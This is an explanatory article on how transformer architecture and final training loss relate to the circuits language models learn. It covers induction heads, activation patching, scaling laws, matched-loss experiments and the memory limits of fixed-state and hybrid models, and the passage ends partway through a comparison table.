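# Architecture, final loss and the circuits transformers learn

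## What are a circuit, an inductive bias and a final loss?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Its architecture, which stays fixed during training, specifies how many layers it has, how they connect and what operation each performs. Its weights are the numbers used in those operations, often billions of them, and training repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's predictions of the training text. Researchers usually compare architectures by their final loss, the prediction error that remains when training ends. Models with different architectures can reach the same final loss but use different internal mechanisms to make their predictions, because an architecture makes some mechanisms easier to build than others.

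### From tokens to probabilities

Most language models use the transformer, a design from 2017, or a descendant of it. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters. The model then looks up a vector for each token, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream at that position, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far, and it does no processing of its own. Whatever an early layer writes therefore stays available unless a later layer cancels it. Different components can write along different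 directions of the vector, so it can hold several facts about one token at once.

Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, and it consists of several heads that run in parallel. A head has a query-key part, which settles where information comes from, and an output-value part, which settles what the head copies. For the query-key part, the head multiplies the stream at the current position by one weight matrix to get a query, and the stream at the current and every earlier position by another to get keys. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension, is that position's score. A softmax (exponentiate every score, then divide by the total) turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*,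 write the output of a head at position i as

output_i = Σ_{j ≤ i} a_ij · x_j · W_OV

where x_j is the stream at position j, a_ij is the attention weight and W_OV is the output-value matrix. The head adds this result to the stream at position i.

The second block, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes MLPs as the layers that enrich the stream with new concepts, a common but loose description. Elhage and colleagues had far less success analyzing MLPs than attention heads, even though MLPs hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into logits, which are scores for every token in the vocabulary,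 and a final softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

### Loss and perplexity

At every position, the right answer is the token that came next in the training text. The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the probability was 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The loss is 0 for a probability of 1 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The model's loss is the average over all tokens, and perplexity is e raised to that average. A loss of 1.39 gives a perplexity of 4, which means that on average the model is as uncertain as if it were picking at random among four tokens.

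Two models can have the same average loss but do well on different tokens. Suppose one model gives the right token a probability of 0.25 at each of two positions, while another gives it 0.5 at the first and 0.125 at the second. The first model's loss is 1.39 nats at both positions. The second model's losses are 0.69 and 2.08 nats, which also average to 1.39. Real evaluations average over far more tokens, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) note in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that many abilities people care about, such as arithmetic, would be barely visible on a loss curve.

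### A circuit for looking things up

The term "circuit" comes from work on image recognition. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defined a circuit as a subgraph of a network, made of features and the weights that connect them. A feature is a direction in the network's activations that stands for something recognisable. One example is a curve detector, which the network builds from simpler detectors for lines and shorter curves in the previous layer. In work on language models, the term is now used more loosely for a set of components, often attention heads, that together carry out an identifiable computation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) adds that researchers typically do not claim to have found the smallest such set.

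A toy task makes this concrete. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, use the sequence

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C

in which letters are keys, the digit after each letter is its value, and the last letter is a query. The right continuation is 3. The pairings change from one sequence to the next, so a memorised table of letters and digits is no help, and the model has to find the answer in the context.

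Transformers commonly solve this by induction, which takes two attention heads in successive layers. The first head attends, at every position, to the position just before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | 2 | C | 3 | F | 9 | D | 1 | C |
| Tag from the first head: "preceded by" | – | A | 2 | C | 3 | F | 9 | D | 1 |

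The second head does its work at position 9. Its query encodes the current token, C. Its keys, however, encode the tags rather than the tokens themselves, so the best match is position 4, the only one with the tag C. The output-value part of the head then copies the token at position 4 and raises the logit of 3. Elhage and colleagues traced this circuit in two-layer transformers that they had stripped of MLPs. (A single ordinary attention layer struggles here, because it scores a position by the token that stands there and has no access to the one before.)

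The rule works for any pair of tokens, whether or not they ever occurred together in training. When Elhage and colleagues fed their model a random string of tokens repeated three times, the heads still matched each token to its earlier occurrence and copied what came next. The circuit also causes characteristic mistakes. Olsson and colleagues tested a model on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* while its induction heads were forming during training. The model got much better at finishing the repeated name "The Dursleys" but worse at "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had twice been followed by "Dursley".

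### How researchers test for a circuit

The most direct way to test a plausible explanation of how a model uses two heads is ablation, which means removing a component, or overwriting its output with zeros, and seeing what the model can no longer do. Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time from small models and measured how much better the models still predicted late tokens in a passage than early ones. In small transformers without MLPs, nearly all of that advantage came from the induction heads. They had no such ablations for their largest models, so their evidence there is mostly correlational.

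Ablation has known defects. Zero is an arbitrary value that the rest of the network may never have received from the component in training, so some researchers substitute the component's average output. A component also carries many kinds of information at once, and deleting it removes them all. Networks sometimes contain backup heads that become active only when the main head is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, making an important head look much less important than it was. "Ablation" can also mean training a new model without some design feature. This is a different experiment because the new model can learn another way to do the same job during training.

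Activation patching is more selective. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts and three runs. The researcher first runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its internal activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation with its saved counterpart from the first run. If the answer moves from Rome toward Paris, that activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

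For the lookup task, the damaged prompt could be A 2 G 3 F 9 D 1 C. The final C now has no earlier C to match, so the model can only guess. The experimenter restores the activation from the intact sequence at one position, between the two layers, and measures the probability of 3. If restoring position 4 repairs the answer, the information that C preceded the value had already reached the value's position by that depth, as induction requires. If restoring position 9 repairs it, the first layer had already moved the answer to the query, with no tagging by an earlier layer. Arora and colleagues call this direct retrieval. If restoring position 3 repairs it, the information was still at the key.

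Arora and colleagues ran this test on small two-layer transformers, with 32 pairs in each sequence and a vocabulary of 8,192 keys and values. A model with a 64-dimensional residual stream gave the right answer a probability of 99.9% on intact sequences and 5.5% after the key was corrupted. Restoring the value position brought the probability back to 99.9%, while restoring the key position left it at 4.3% and restoring the query position left it at 6.4%, a clearer difference than is usually found outside toy tasks.

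Patching can miss a component when the answer depends on two at once, because restoring only one of them leaves the output unchanged. *PatchLens* is therefore too quick to treat an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was somewhere else. In such cases, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the reverse experiment, which puts damaged activations into an intact run to see what breaks. Restoring a behaviour shows that an activation was sufficient, breaking it shows that the activation was necessary, and neither result implies the other. The choice of damaged prompt matters just as much. Changing the first C to G traces the key, while changing the 3 to a 7 would trace the value and might point to different components.

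### Inductive bias, and what it means to "represent" a circuit

Induction and direct retrieval both give the answer 3, so a training set of correct answers does not favour one over the other. Any preference has to come from inductive bias, which *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018), following a definition from 1980, describes as what lets a learning algorithm prefer one solution to another independently of the data. Architecture is one source of inductive bias, and the same paper also lists weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero), normalisation, the order of the training examples and the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights). If two models also differed in these other ways, a difference between their circuits is weak evidence about the effect of architecture.

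The claim that an architecture "can represent" a circuit can mean any of three things. The weakest is that the circuit is expressible, meaning that some setting of the weights, however contrived, computes the function. This condition is often easy to meet. *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (Hampe, Strobl et al., 2025) cites a proof that transformers with one attention layer can approximate any function, but the construction generally needs a network whose size grows exponentially with input length.

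So it matters whether a transformer can express a circuit with few layers, few heads and short vectors. Hampe and colleagues measure the resources needed as the number of heads times the vector length times the bits of precision per number. For the same kind of key-value lookup as in the running example, they show that one layer with one head and vectors of four numbers is enough when each key already shares a position with its value. The precision needs to grow only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The input to the second induction head is roughly like this after the first head has done its tagging.

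To be learnable, a circuit must also have weights that ordinary training can find in a realistic amount of training. When Hampe and colleagues trained small transformers on this easy version, the models learned it only with longer vectors than the hand-built solution needs. The gap between what can be built and what is learned is much wider for parity, the task of telling whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones. Transformers that compute parity exist on paper, but *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) found that trained ones failed to fit even their training examples. Across the paper's tasks, theories that declared a problem hard were right much more often than theories that declared one easy, which makes sense if "easy" meant only that someone could write down the weights. People who disagree about architectures often have different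 properties in mind, and a proof that no circuit can solve a task with limited resources does not contradict a proof that one exists when resources are unlimited.

### Models with a fixed memory

Attention has a price. A transformer keeps the keys and values of every past token, so its memory grows with the text. Fixed-state models, which include state space models such as Mamba and linear attention models such as Gated DeltaNet, compress the past into a memory whose size never changes. In the version of Gated DeltaNet that Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, use, the memory of each head is a matrix S, and every new token updates it:

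S_t = α_t · S_{t−1} · (I − 2β_t · k_t · k_tᵀ) + v_t · k_tᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing by itself. The factor α fades old content, the bracketed term revises what the matrix held under the key k, and the last term stores the value v under that key. Multiplying S by a query reads the memory out. For a text of about 32,000 tokens, one such layer needs 1.05 MiB of memory, compared with 128 MiB for an attention layer of a common memory-saving type. The drawback is that fixed-state models tend to struggle with copying and recall. In the running example, the link between C and 3 must already be in the matrix when the final C arrives, along with everything else the model has kept.

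Hybrid models interleave the two kinds of layer. Merrill and colleagues place one full attention layer after every three Gated DeltaNet layers. According to Raschka's *hybrid attention*, the 60-layer version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 repeats the same group of four 15 times, while Kimi Linear, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, has 20 fixed-state layers and 7 attention layers. A November 2026 entry in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.8-27B, still uses the three-to-one ratio, with 48 DeltaNet layers and 16 attention layers.

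## Why are architectures compared on loss, and what is the case against it?

A developer choosing between a hybrid and a plain transformer can train small versions of both and see which reaches the lower loss. Loss is a convenient measure because training already computes it. It is also much steadier than a score on a few hundred questions, because every token of the evaluation text counts toward it. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, warns that a different random start or a different order of the training data can swing benchmark accuracy by 2–4%, so a two-point gain may be noise.

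Loss also falls in a regular way as models grow. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the most common form of this scaling law:

L(p, d) = ε + ζ / p^ι + η / d^κ

Here p is the number of parameters, d is the amount of training data, and ε is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove. Researchers fit the remaining constants to small models and then estimate the loss of a large one before training it. This saves considerable compute because, if parameters and data grow in proportion, one run with a billion parameters uses as much as 1,024 runs with 34 million.

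Comparing models on loss is fair only if they use the same tokenizer and the same text. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces leaves the model with fewer but harder predictions, so its loss per token is higher even if it predicts the text equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens fixes this. There is no equally simple correction for different training corpora, because some text is more predictable than other text.

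Loss comparisons also depend on tuning. When Lourie and colleagues tried 4 combinations of hyperparameters (training settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer picks by hand) per model size, they saw no scaling law. They needed 256 combinations for an accurate one. They then compared two places to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers in the residual stream at a standard scale. Post-norm puts them after each block has added its output to the stream, and pre-norm puts them before the block reads from it. Pre-norm scaled better across the sizes they trained, up to 134 million parameters. Beyond that, the predicted ranking depended on whether the two designs share the same ε. Pre-norm stays ahead if they do, but post-norm eventually overtakes it if each has its own.

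### The defence: models with equal loss have equal abilities

Few people care about next-token prediction for its own sake, so the case for comparing architectures on loss depends on its link to the model's abilities. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provided the best-known evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on 12 benchmarks in English and Chinese. When they plotted score against loss, the points from all three models fell on the same curve. A small model trained for longer did about as well as a large one trained more briefly if their losses were equal. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996 on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA and −0.80 on the exam benchmark MMLU. It was weaker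 on MMLU partly because scores there stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

All these models shared one architecture, one tokenizer and one corpus, and Du and colleagues list architecture among the factors they did not consider. Their result is therefore evidence that model size and length of training matter little once the loss is known, but not that a transformer and a fixed-state model with the same loss can do the same things.

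Later work has extended the claim to architecture. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) reports that even the difference between Llama, a transformer, and Mamba has a limited effect on how a model's losses on different datasets relate. Lourie and colleagues build on this to describe a "perplexity-capability correspondence", in which models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same perplexity. When they compared pre-norm and post-norm models, both fell on the same trend.

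That check is narrow. The two designs have the same attention heads and MLPs and differ only in where the normalisation sits. The benchmarks also had to be easy enough for very small models to beat chance, like the easy half of ARC, a set of school science questions. A skill that neither design has at that size cannot reveal an exception to the trend. Even if the scores matched perfectly, the models might reach their answers by different circuits.

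### The argument against loss, premise by premise

The argument starts from the fact that loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose a model needs some lookup skill on only 0.5% of tokens, and that a model without it loses 2 nats on each of them. That is a bad failure, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of 0.12 instead of 0.9. But the average loss rises by only 0.005 × 2 = 0.01 nats. At a loss of 1.60, perplexity goes from 4.95 to 5.00. The model without the skill could make up the whole deficit by being about 1% better on everything else, say by giving right tokens a probability of 0.202 where its rival gives 0.200. The two would then tie. (The premise has less force for skills that a model uses constantly, since those do move the average.)

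Loss also depends on both accuracy and confidence. Suppose two models make a long series of two-way choices. Model A is right 80% of the time and always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.8. Model B is right 85% of the time but always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.98. A's loss is 0.50 nats and B's is 0.60, because each confident mistake adds a lot to B's loss. Ranking by loss therefore picks the less accurate model. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) analyses this trade-off in general and finds that a more confident model gets a better perplexity only if its accuracy has risen to match. This makes loss a less reliable guide to ability, though it doesn't directly concern circuits.

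The premise that concerns circuits is that many settings of the weights have the same loss. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, give an example simple enough to solve by hand. Each string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, one bracket is hidden, and a one-layer transformer predicts whether it was an opening or closing bracket. One solution is to count, with attention adding up the visible brackets and two neurons detecting which kind is one short. Another uses a large number of neurons with random weights and combines their outputs to get the right answer. Both solutions predict the hidden bracket perfectly, so the same architecture can reach the same loss on the same task with different circuits. When the task is instead to measure how unbalanced the brackets in a random string are, the counting neurons are useful and the random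 ones are not.

A still simpler model shows what a loss value leaves open. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, consider a linear model that predicts z = Xw + b, where X holds the inputs, w the weights and b a constant offset. The residual r = z − y is the list of errors on n examples, and the squared-error loss is

L = ‖r‖² / 2n

The loss L determines the length of the error vector r but not its direction. Suppose two models are trained on the same two examples, with inputs 1 and −1. If one has errors (1, 1) and the other (1, −1), both have a loss of 0.5. The first model's predictions are both too high, so the next training step would change only the bias b. The second model's prediction is too high for input 1 and too low for input −1, so the next step would change only the weight w.

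This geometric result supports few conclusions about language models, because they train on a different loss and a linear model has essentially no circuits. Zhang and colleagues then compared small networks at matched training loss, and most of the effect of the learning rate disappeared. Network width and activation function, which are both architectural choices, still produced distinct patterns in how training distributed its updates, and so did batch size.

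These premises imply that equal loss does not guarantee equal circuits. Training could still lead very different architectures to the same circuit every time, and only experiments can show whether it does.

### What happens when researchers hold loss equal

Liu and colleagues also ran larger experiments on artificial text. Because they generated some of it from a known grammar, they could calculate the lowest loss any model could reach, which was 3.196. They trained one transformer of 235 million parameters normally (with AdamW, a standard optimizer) and a second with an extra objective designed to spoil it for later tasks. They also considered a hypothetical lookup table whose internal vectors are simply the correct probabilities. For each of the three, a linear classifier then had to recover grammatical categories from the internal vectors:

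| Model | Loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the spoiling objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the lowest possible loss but the worst results. Liu and colleagues also found that larger models beat smaller ones at the same loss, by 2.0 to 6.9 points on three artificial datasets, and that accuracy kept rising after the loss stopped falling. This seems to contradict Du and colleagues' finding that size does not matter at equal loss, but two differences between the studies could explain it. Liu and colleagues saw the effect most clearly near the minimum possible loss, which models of real text do not approach. They also trained new classifiers on their models, whereas Du and colleagues only prompted theirs.

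*Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the same question on real text. Training data mixes sources such as maths, code and general prose. The same average loss can come from weights that are close to ideal for every source, or from a compromise that is far from ideal for each. A standard optimizer computes the gradients of several batches at the same weights, adds them up and takes one step. Nexus takes a small step after each batch on a copy of the model, then passes the total movement to the standard optimizer. On average, this favours directions that help several batches at once.

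On a model with 3 billion parameters, the pretraining loss was 1.602 with Nexus and 1.606 with AdamW alone. With Nexus, accuracy rose from 44% to 59% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 32% to 40% on the harder MATH problems, and from 43% to 47% on the coding test HumanEval. It fell from 32.8% to 29.6% on GPQA, a science reasoning test. The average over eight benchmarks rose by 3.2 points. GSM8K accounts for more than half of that, and the other seven gained about 1.5 points on average. The model's loss on the benchmark tasks, a steadier measure, fell on all eight, by an average of 0.032, which is eight times the drop in pretraining loss. On a model with 1 billion parameters, the two pretraining losses were identical and the average gain was 1.7 points.

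If these numbers hold up elsewhere, perplexity and capability do not always correspond, even when two optimizers use the same data. The correspondence may still be a decent rule of thumb, since in the same experiments another optimizer, Muon, cut the loss by 0.029 and raised average accuracy by 2.3 points. Chen and colleagues count a loss difference as meaningful only if it exceeds 0.01, a threshold too high to detect the missing lookup skill in the example above.

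Nexus and the experiments by Liu and colleagues show that models with the same loss can differ in ability, but neither group compared architectures or looked for circuits. Nexus changed the optimizer and kept the Llama design. Liu and colleagues changed the training method, the length of training and the size of the model, within one family of architectures at a time. It is hard to credit the differences in ability to architecture, because in the cleanest comparisons the models had the same architecture.

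In *Beyond Perplexity*, Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) trained models of 60 to 350 million parameters in the ordinary way and with five low-rank methods, which save memory by restricting the weights or their updates to fewer independent directions. Two of the five, CoLA and SLTrain, change the architecture itself. The researchers averaged the weights of two models trained by different methods, in varying proportions, and measured the loss of each mixture. The loss rose between the two models, and this barrier grew as training went on, so the methods had settled in separate low-loss regions. They left CoLA out of this test because its weights do not convert to the ordinary form, but its internal activations ended up roughly at right angles to those of the ordinary model.

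Perplexities in this study were sometimes close but not equal, and neither measurement identifies a circuit. Two networks would also look unrelated on a test of direction if they performed the same computation with their internal coordinates in a different order. More practically, perplexity did not predict benchmark performance at every model size, and predictions improved when Shivagunde and colleagues added measures of the weights and the surrounding loss surface.

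### Who makes the argument, and a different complaint about loss

The parts of this argument seem to have appeared in separate papers. Liu and colleagues cite a finding by Tay and others that a deep, narrow transformer did better on downstream tasks than a wide, shallow one with the same loss. Allen-Zhu criticises architecture research for relying on perplexity, because natural text mixes many skills and a good average can hide poor reasoning. A later part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), adds that loss is informative about language modelling but not very informative about skills that depend on the context. It is less settled whether the argument extends from abilities to circuits. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) includes among its open problems how the shape of the loss surface relates to architecture and learned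 features, and in what sense models with different training learn similar representations.

Another reason to distrust small differences in loss, unrelated to circuits, is the view that architecture research mainly serves to remove bottlenecks that would stop models from scaling further, and that a slightly lower loss at a fixed size is a side effect. Attention removed two of these bottlenecks, the fixed-size memory of earlier recurrent networks and the fading of training signals over long sequences. The residual stream removed a similar bottleneck on depth. A more recent example is QK normalisation, which rescales queries and keys so that attention scores cannot grow without limit. It does little to lower the loss of a small model but is very important for keeping a large model's training stable.

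People who hold this view can still accept loss as the final measure. They object that a small experiment measures it too early, before the bottleneck starts to limit performance, and a large enough experiment would resolve this objection. The argument about circuits applies at any size, even to two finished models with exactly the same loss. Both concerns apply to fixed-state models, whose limited memory is a bottleneck for long texts and also restricts which lookup circuits they can use.

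### Two tests

Architecture, data, optimizer and scale together determine the weights that training produces, and those weights determine both the model's circuits and its loss. Architecture and loss are therefore not rival explanations of the circuits. Loss can be a useful sign of how far training has progressed, but it does not cause a model to use induction rather than direct retrieval.

Two experiments can help determine whether a model's architecture or its final loss better predicts the circuits inside it. In a matched-loss comparison, researchers train different architectures to the same loss on the same data and check whether their circuits differ. In the other experiment, they keep the architecture fixed, vary the loss through model size or length of training, and check whether the circuits stay alike. If circuits differ between architectures at equal loss and stay alike within an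 architecture as the loss changes, then architecture is the better predictor.

Both experiments need a baseline, because two runs of the same architecture from different random starts may also end up with different circuits. A difference between architectures means little unless it is larger than the difference between such runs. Matching the loss also introduces a confound, since the weaker architecture usually needs more parameters or more training to reach the same loss, and the two models then differ in something besides architecture.

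A matched-loss comparison also may not show that architecture matters. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes an attempt to eliminate symbolic mechanisms. The researchers trained three transformers, each without one feature that seemed relevant to symbolic computation, and networks made only of MLPs. Symbolic mechanisms still emerged. Whether a model could handle familiar tokens swapping roles depended on the training data. Both transformers and pure MLPs failed when the vocabulary was small and tokens strongly favoured particular roles, and recovered as the vocabulary grew.

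## Which circuits can an architecture express, and at what cost?

Some architectures can express a given circuit only in a large model. Induction, for example, means finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and returning the token that followed it. In the sequence A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, it returns 3. Two small attention heads in successive layers can do this, but a single ordinary attention layer can do it only if its size grows with the length of the text. Theorists measure these requirements in layers, heads, vector entries and bits of memory. Their results hold for every setting of the weights, so they don't depend on the data or the optimizer.

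### Why a single attention layer struggles with induction

Before the first attention layer, the residual stream at each position holds only the token there and perhaps its place in the text. The score between the last position i and an earlier position j is therefore a function of two tokens and two positions:

score(i, j) = q(x_i, i) · k(x_j, j)

Two short sequences show why this is not enough:

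| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Right continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sequence | A | 2 | C | 3 | C | 3 |
| Second sequence | C | 2 | A | 3 | C | 2 |

The key at a value's position doesn't depend on the letter before it, so the keys at positions 2 and 4 are the same in both sequences, as is the query at position 5. A head that attends more to the 3 than to the 2 in the first sequence must therefore do the same in the second, where the answer is 2. The head could attend to the earlier C, which does match the query, but it would then copy C. Olsson and colleagues give this limitation as the reason induction heads do not form in one-layer models.

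Elhage and colleagues showed that a one-layer transformer without MLPs amounts to tables of "skip-trigrams", which raise the probability of a next token given the current token and one earlier token. A head that has learned "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also wrongly raises the probability of "keep … in bay". This happens because its query-key part links "keep" with "in" and its output-value part links "keep" with "bay", but neither part depends on all three words at once.

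Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that many heads together can get around the problem only if the transformer is very large. The proof uses a game in which Alice holds k secret bits and Bob holds a number i and wants the i-th bit. Only Alice may send a message, and she does not know i. She has to send at least k bits, since any of them might be the one he needs.

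Alice's bits go at every second position of a sequence. Bob fills the positions in between with zeros, except for a question mark just before the i-th bit, and the sequence ends with another question mark. Induction on that last token returns the bit Bob wants. In a one-layer model, the attention to each of Alice's tokens depends only on the final question mark, her token and its position, all of which she knows. So for each head she can add up her half of the weighted average and send Bob one vector and one total weight. Bob adds his half and computes the answer. The message's length is proportional to h · m · p, where h is the number of heads, m the vector length and p the bits of precision. Since the message must contain k bits, h · m · p must grow at least in proportion to the sequence length n.

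With two layers, the number of heads and the vector length can stay fixed, and only the precision has to grow with log n. The proof does not apply to two layers because, after the first layer, the vectors at Alice's positions also depend on Bob's tokens.

The theorem does not exclude induction in a single layer of ordinary size for a text of a few thousand tokens. With 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the product is 65,536. But the layer's weights would have to compress the whole text into the last position and process it there, and training probably would not find such weights. Sanford and colleagues cite an experiment by Bietti and others in which one-layer transformers were hard to train on this task and two-layer ones were not.

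### Two ways to make induction cheap

Adding a second layer works because the first layer can write the previous token into the residual stream, and the second can then use it in its keys. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each and no MLPs are enough. In its construction, the first layer needs only positions to find the previous token, and the second needs only the similarity between tokens.

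Trained models can learn the same division of labour. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) describes two-layer models with one head per layer and vectors of 64 numbers, trained on key-value lookup. In a variant whose attention follows a discrete matching rule, the attention weights show the same two steps. An ordinary softmax transformer used the same mechanism, but it was harder to trace because some of the attention was spread over other tokens.

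The alternative is to keep one layer and change the keys. Olsson and colleagues tried this with a "smeared key", which mixes each key with the one before it:

k_j ← s · k_j + (1 − s) · k_{j−1}

The model learns one number s, between 0 and 1, for each head. If s is close to 0, the key at position 4 of the running example is the key of C, so the final C attends there and copies the 3. With this change, one-layer models did learn to predict late tokens in a passage much better than early ones, and deeper models learned to do so earlier in training. This is unusually direct evidence that architecture affects a circuit, because the two designs differ in one number per head.

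A smeared key is the smallest case of a short convolution, which replaces the vector at each position with a weighted sum of the last few vectors, using the same weights at every position. *On the Power of Convolution Augmented Transformer* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proved that one attention layer solves the lookup task if a convolution shifts the keys by one step. A longer filter can combine several tokens into one key, so that the model looks up what followed "The Lord of the" rather than what followed "the". Mamba also has a short convolution, which could serve the same purpose.

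Some lookups take several steps. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) defines a "k-hop" version of induction. In its example string, b a e b c a b e b d e a, the first hop goes from the final a back to the previous a. The letter after that a is b, so the one-hop answer is b. The second hop goes from that b back to the previous b, which is followed by c, so the two-hop answer is c. If a standard conjecture about parallel computation holds, the number of layers a transformer of modest size needs for this task grows at least as fast as log k.

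### What a fixed memory cannot hold

Fixed-state models face a different limit. Suppose a model must read n tokens from a vocabulary of size V and then repeat them. Once it has read the last one, everything it will write depends on its state. Each state leads to one output, so the model can copy at most as many different texts as it has states. There are V^n possible texts and 2^b states of b bits, and copying them all requires

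b ≥ n · log₂ V

To copy any text of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,024, a model needs 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 bits of state. With 9,999 bits it fails on at least half of all such texts, and with 9,990 bits it copies at most one in 1,024. More parameters or a better update rule cannot help, because neither increases the number of states.

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves this bound for every model with a fixed-size state, then shows how a two-layer transformer copies. The transformer takes the last few tokens it has written, finds the same run in the original, and writes the token that came next. This is induction that matches several tokens instead of one. It fails only if the run occurs twice in the original. For random text, the probability of a repeated run of r tokens is below n² / V^r. In the example above, runs of two tokens are too short because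 this limit is 95%, but for runs of three it is below 0.1%. The transformer's vectors therefore need to grow only with the logarithm of the text length. Its memory of keys and values still grows in proportion to the text, but according to the paper this is close to the minimum for copying.

Real fixed-state models usually have enough bits to store short texts. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits could store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The 1.05 MiB state of one Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid holds about 8.8 million bits, enough in principle for roughly half a million tokens. The counting argument therefore cannot explain failures on short texts, so Jelassi and colleagues ran experiments to test whether a gap with transformers appears anyway.

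In experiments with models of about 160 million parameters, transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba models to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers also seemed to use the predicted method. When the researchers planted repeated runs in the text, the accuracy of one transformer held steady for runs of up to four tokens and fell from five onward.

They then varied the order of the inputs in a lookup task. When the text came first and the key to look up came last, fixed-state models did badly on strings longer than those in training. When the key came first, the same models handled longer strings perfectly, since a model that already has the key can ignore everything that does not match it. Memory was evidently the obstacle when the key came last.

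Jelassi and colleagues also compared two families of language models, Pythia (transformers) and Mamba, which were trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. The Mamba models had slightly lower perplexity than Pythia models of similar size. But given a phone book of 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia, with 410 million parameters, retrieved numbers more accurately than the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion. Different groups had trained the two families, so architecture may not explain the entire retrieval gap.

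Recurrent networks can also have the advantage over transformers. A small recurrent network can check whether brackets match, up to a fixed depth of nesting, while a one-layer transformer has to grow with the length of the string to do so. Transformers with more layers can do it too. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024) conclude in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* that state space models and transformers have "overlapping but distinct strengths", and that state space models have simple solutions to some problems that require tracking a changing state.

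### Comparing the cheaper substitutes for attention

Dozens of designs try to use less computation than full attention, and proving a separate theorem about each would be tedious. In *Efficient language models as arithmetic circuits*, Arora, Eyuboglu and Rudra (2024) treat them all as arithmetic circuits, which are networks of additions and multiplications. An arithmetic circuit describes a whole calculation and is different from the circuits that researchers find inside trained models. Its size is the number of operations, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that must happen one after another.

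They apply this to gated convolutions, which multiply a sequence, position by position, with a filtered copy of itself. If the filter shifts the copy by four places, the model compares every token with the token four places back. The shift does not depend on the text. To find a match at an unknown distance, the model needs a great many shifts or a great many layers. Arora, Eyuboglu and Rudra prove that one simple layer, BaseConv, can imitate any gated convolution at little extra cost, so a result about BaseConv covers the whole class. For multi-query recall, in which a text contains several lookups, the number of BaseConv layers has to grow with the length of the text. *Zoology* (2023) gives a construction in which two attention layers are enough at any length. (The method handles only sums and products, so it has to approximate the exponential in softmax.)

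Linear attention gives up less, because what it stores does depend on the text. Ye (2026), in *Limitations and Comparisons of Attention Mechanisms*, compares designs on a task called function evaluation. The model reads a table of n entries, each a number from 1 to n, and must then return the entry at a given place. There are n^n possible tables, so the state has to hold n · log₂ n bits. The sizes below are in terms of the number of layers L, heads H, numbers per head d and bits per number p:

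| Type of attention | Size needed for a table of n entries |
|---|---|
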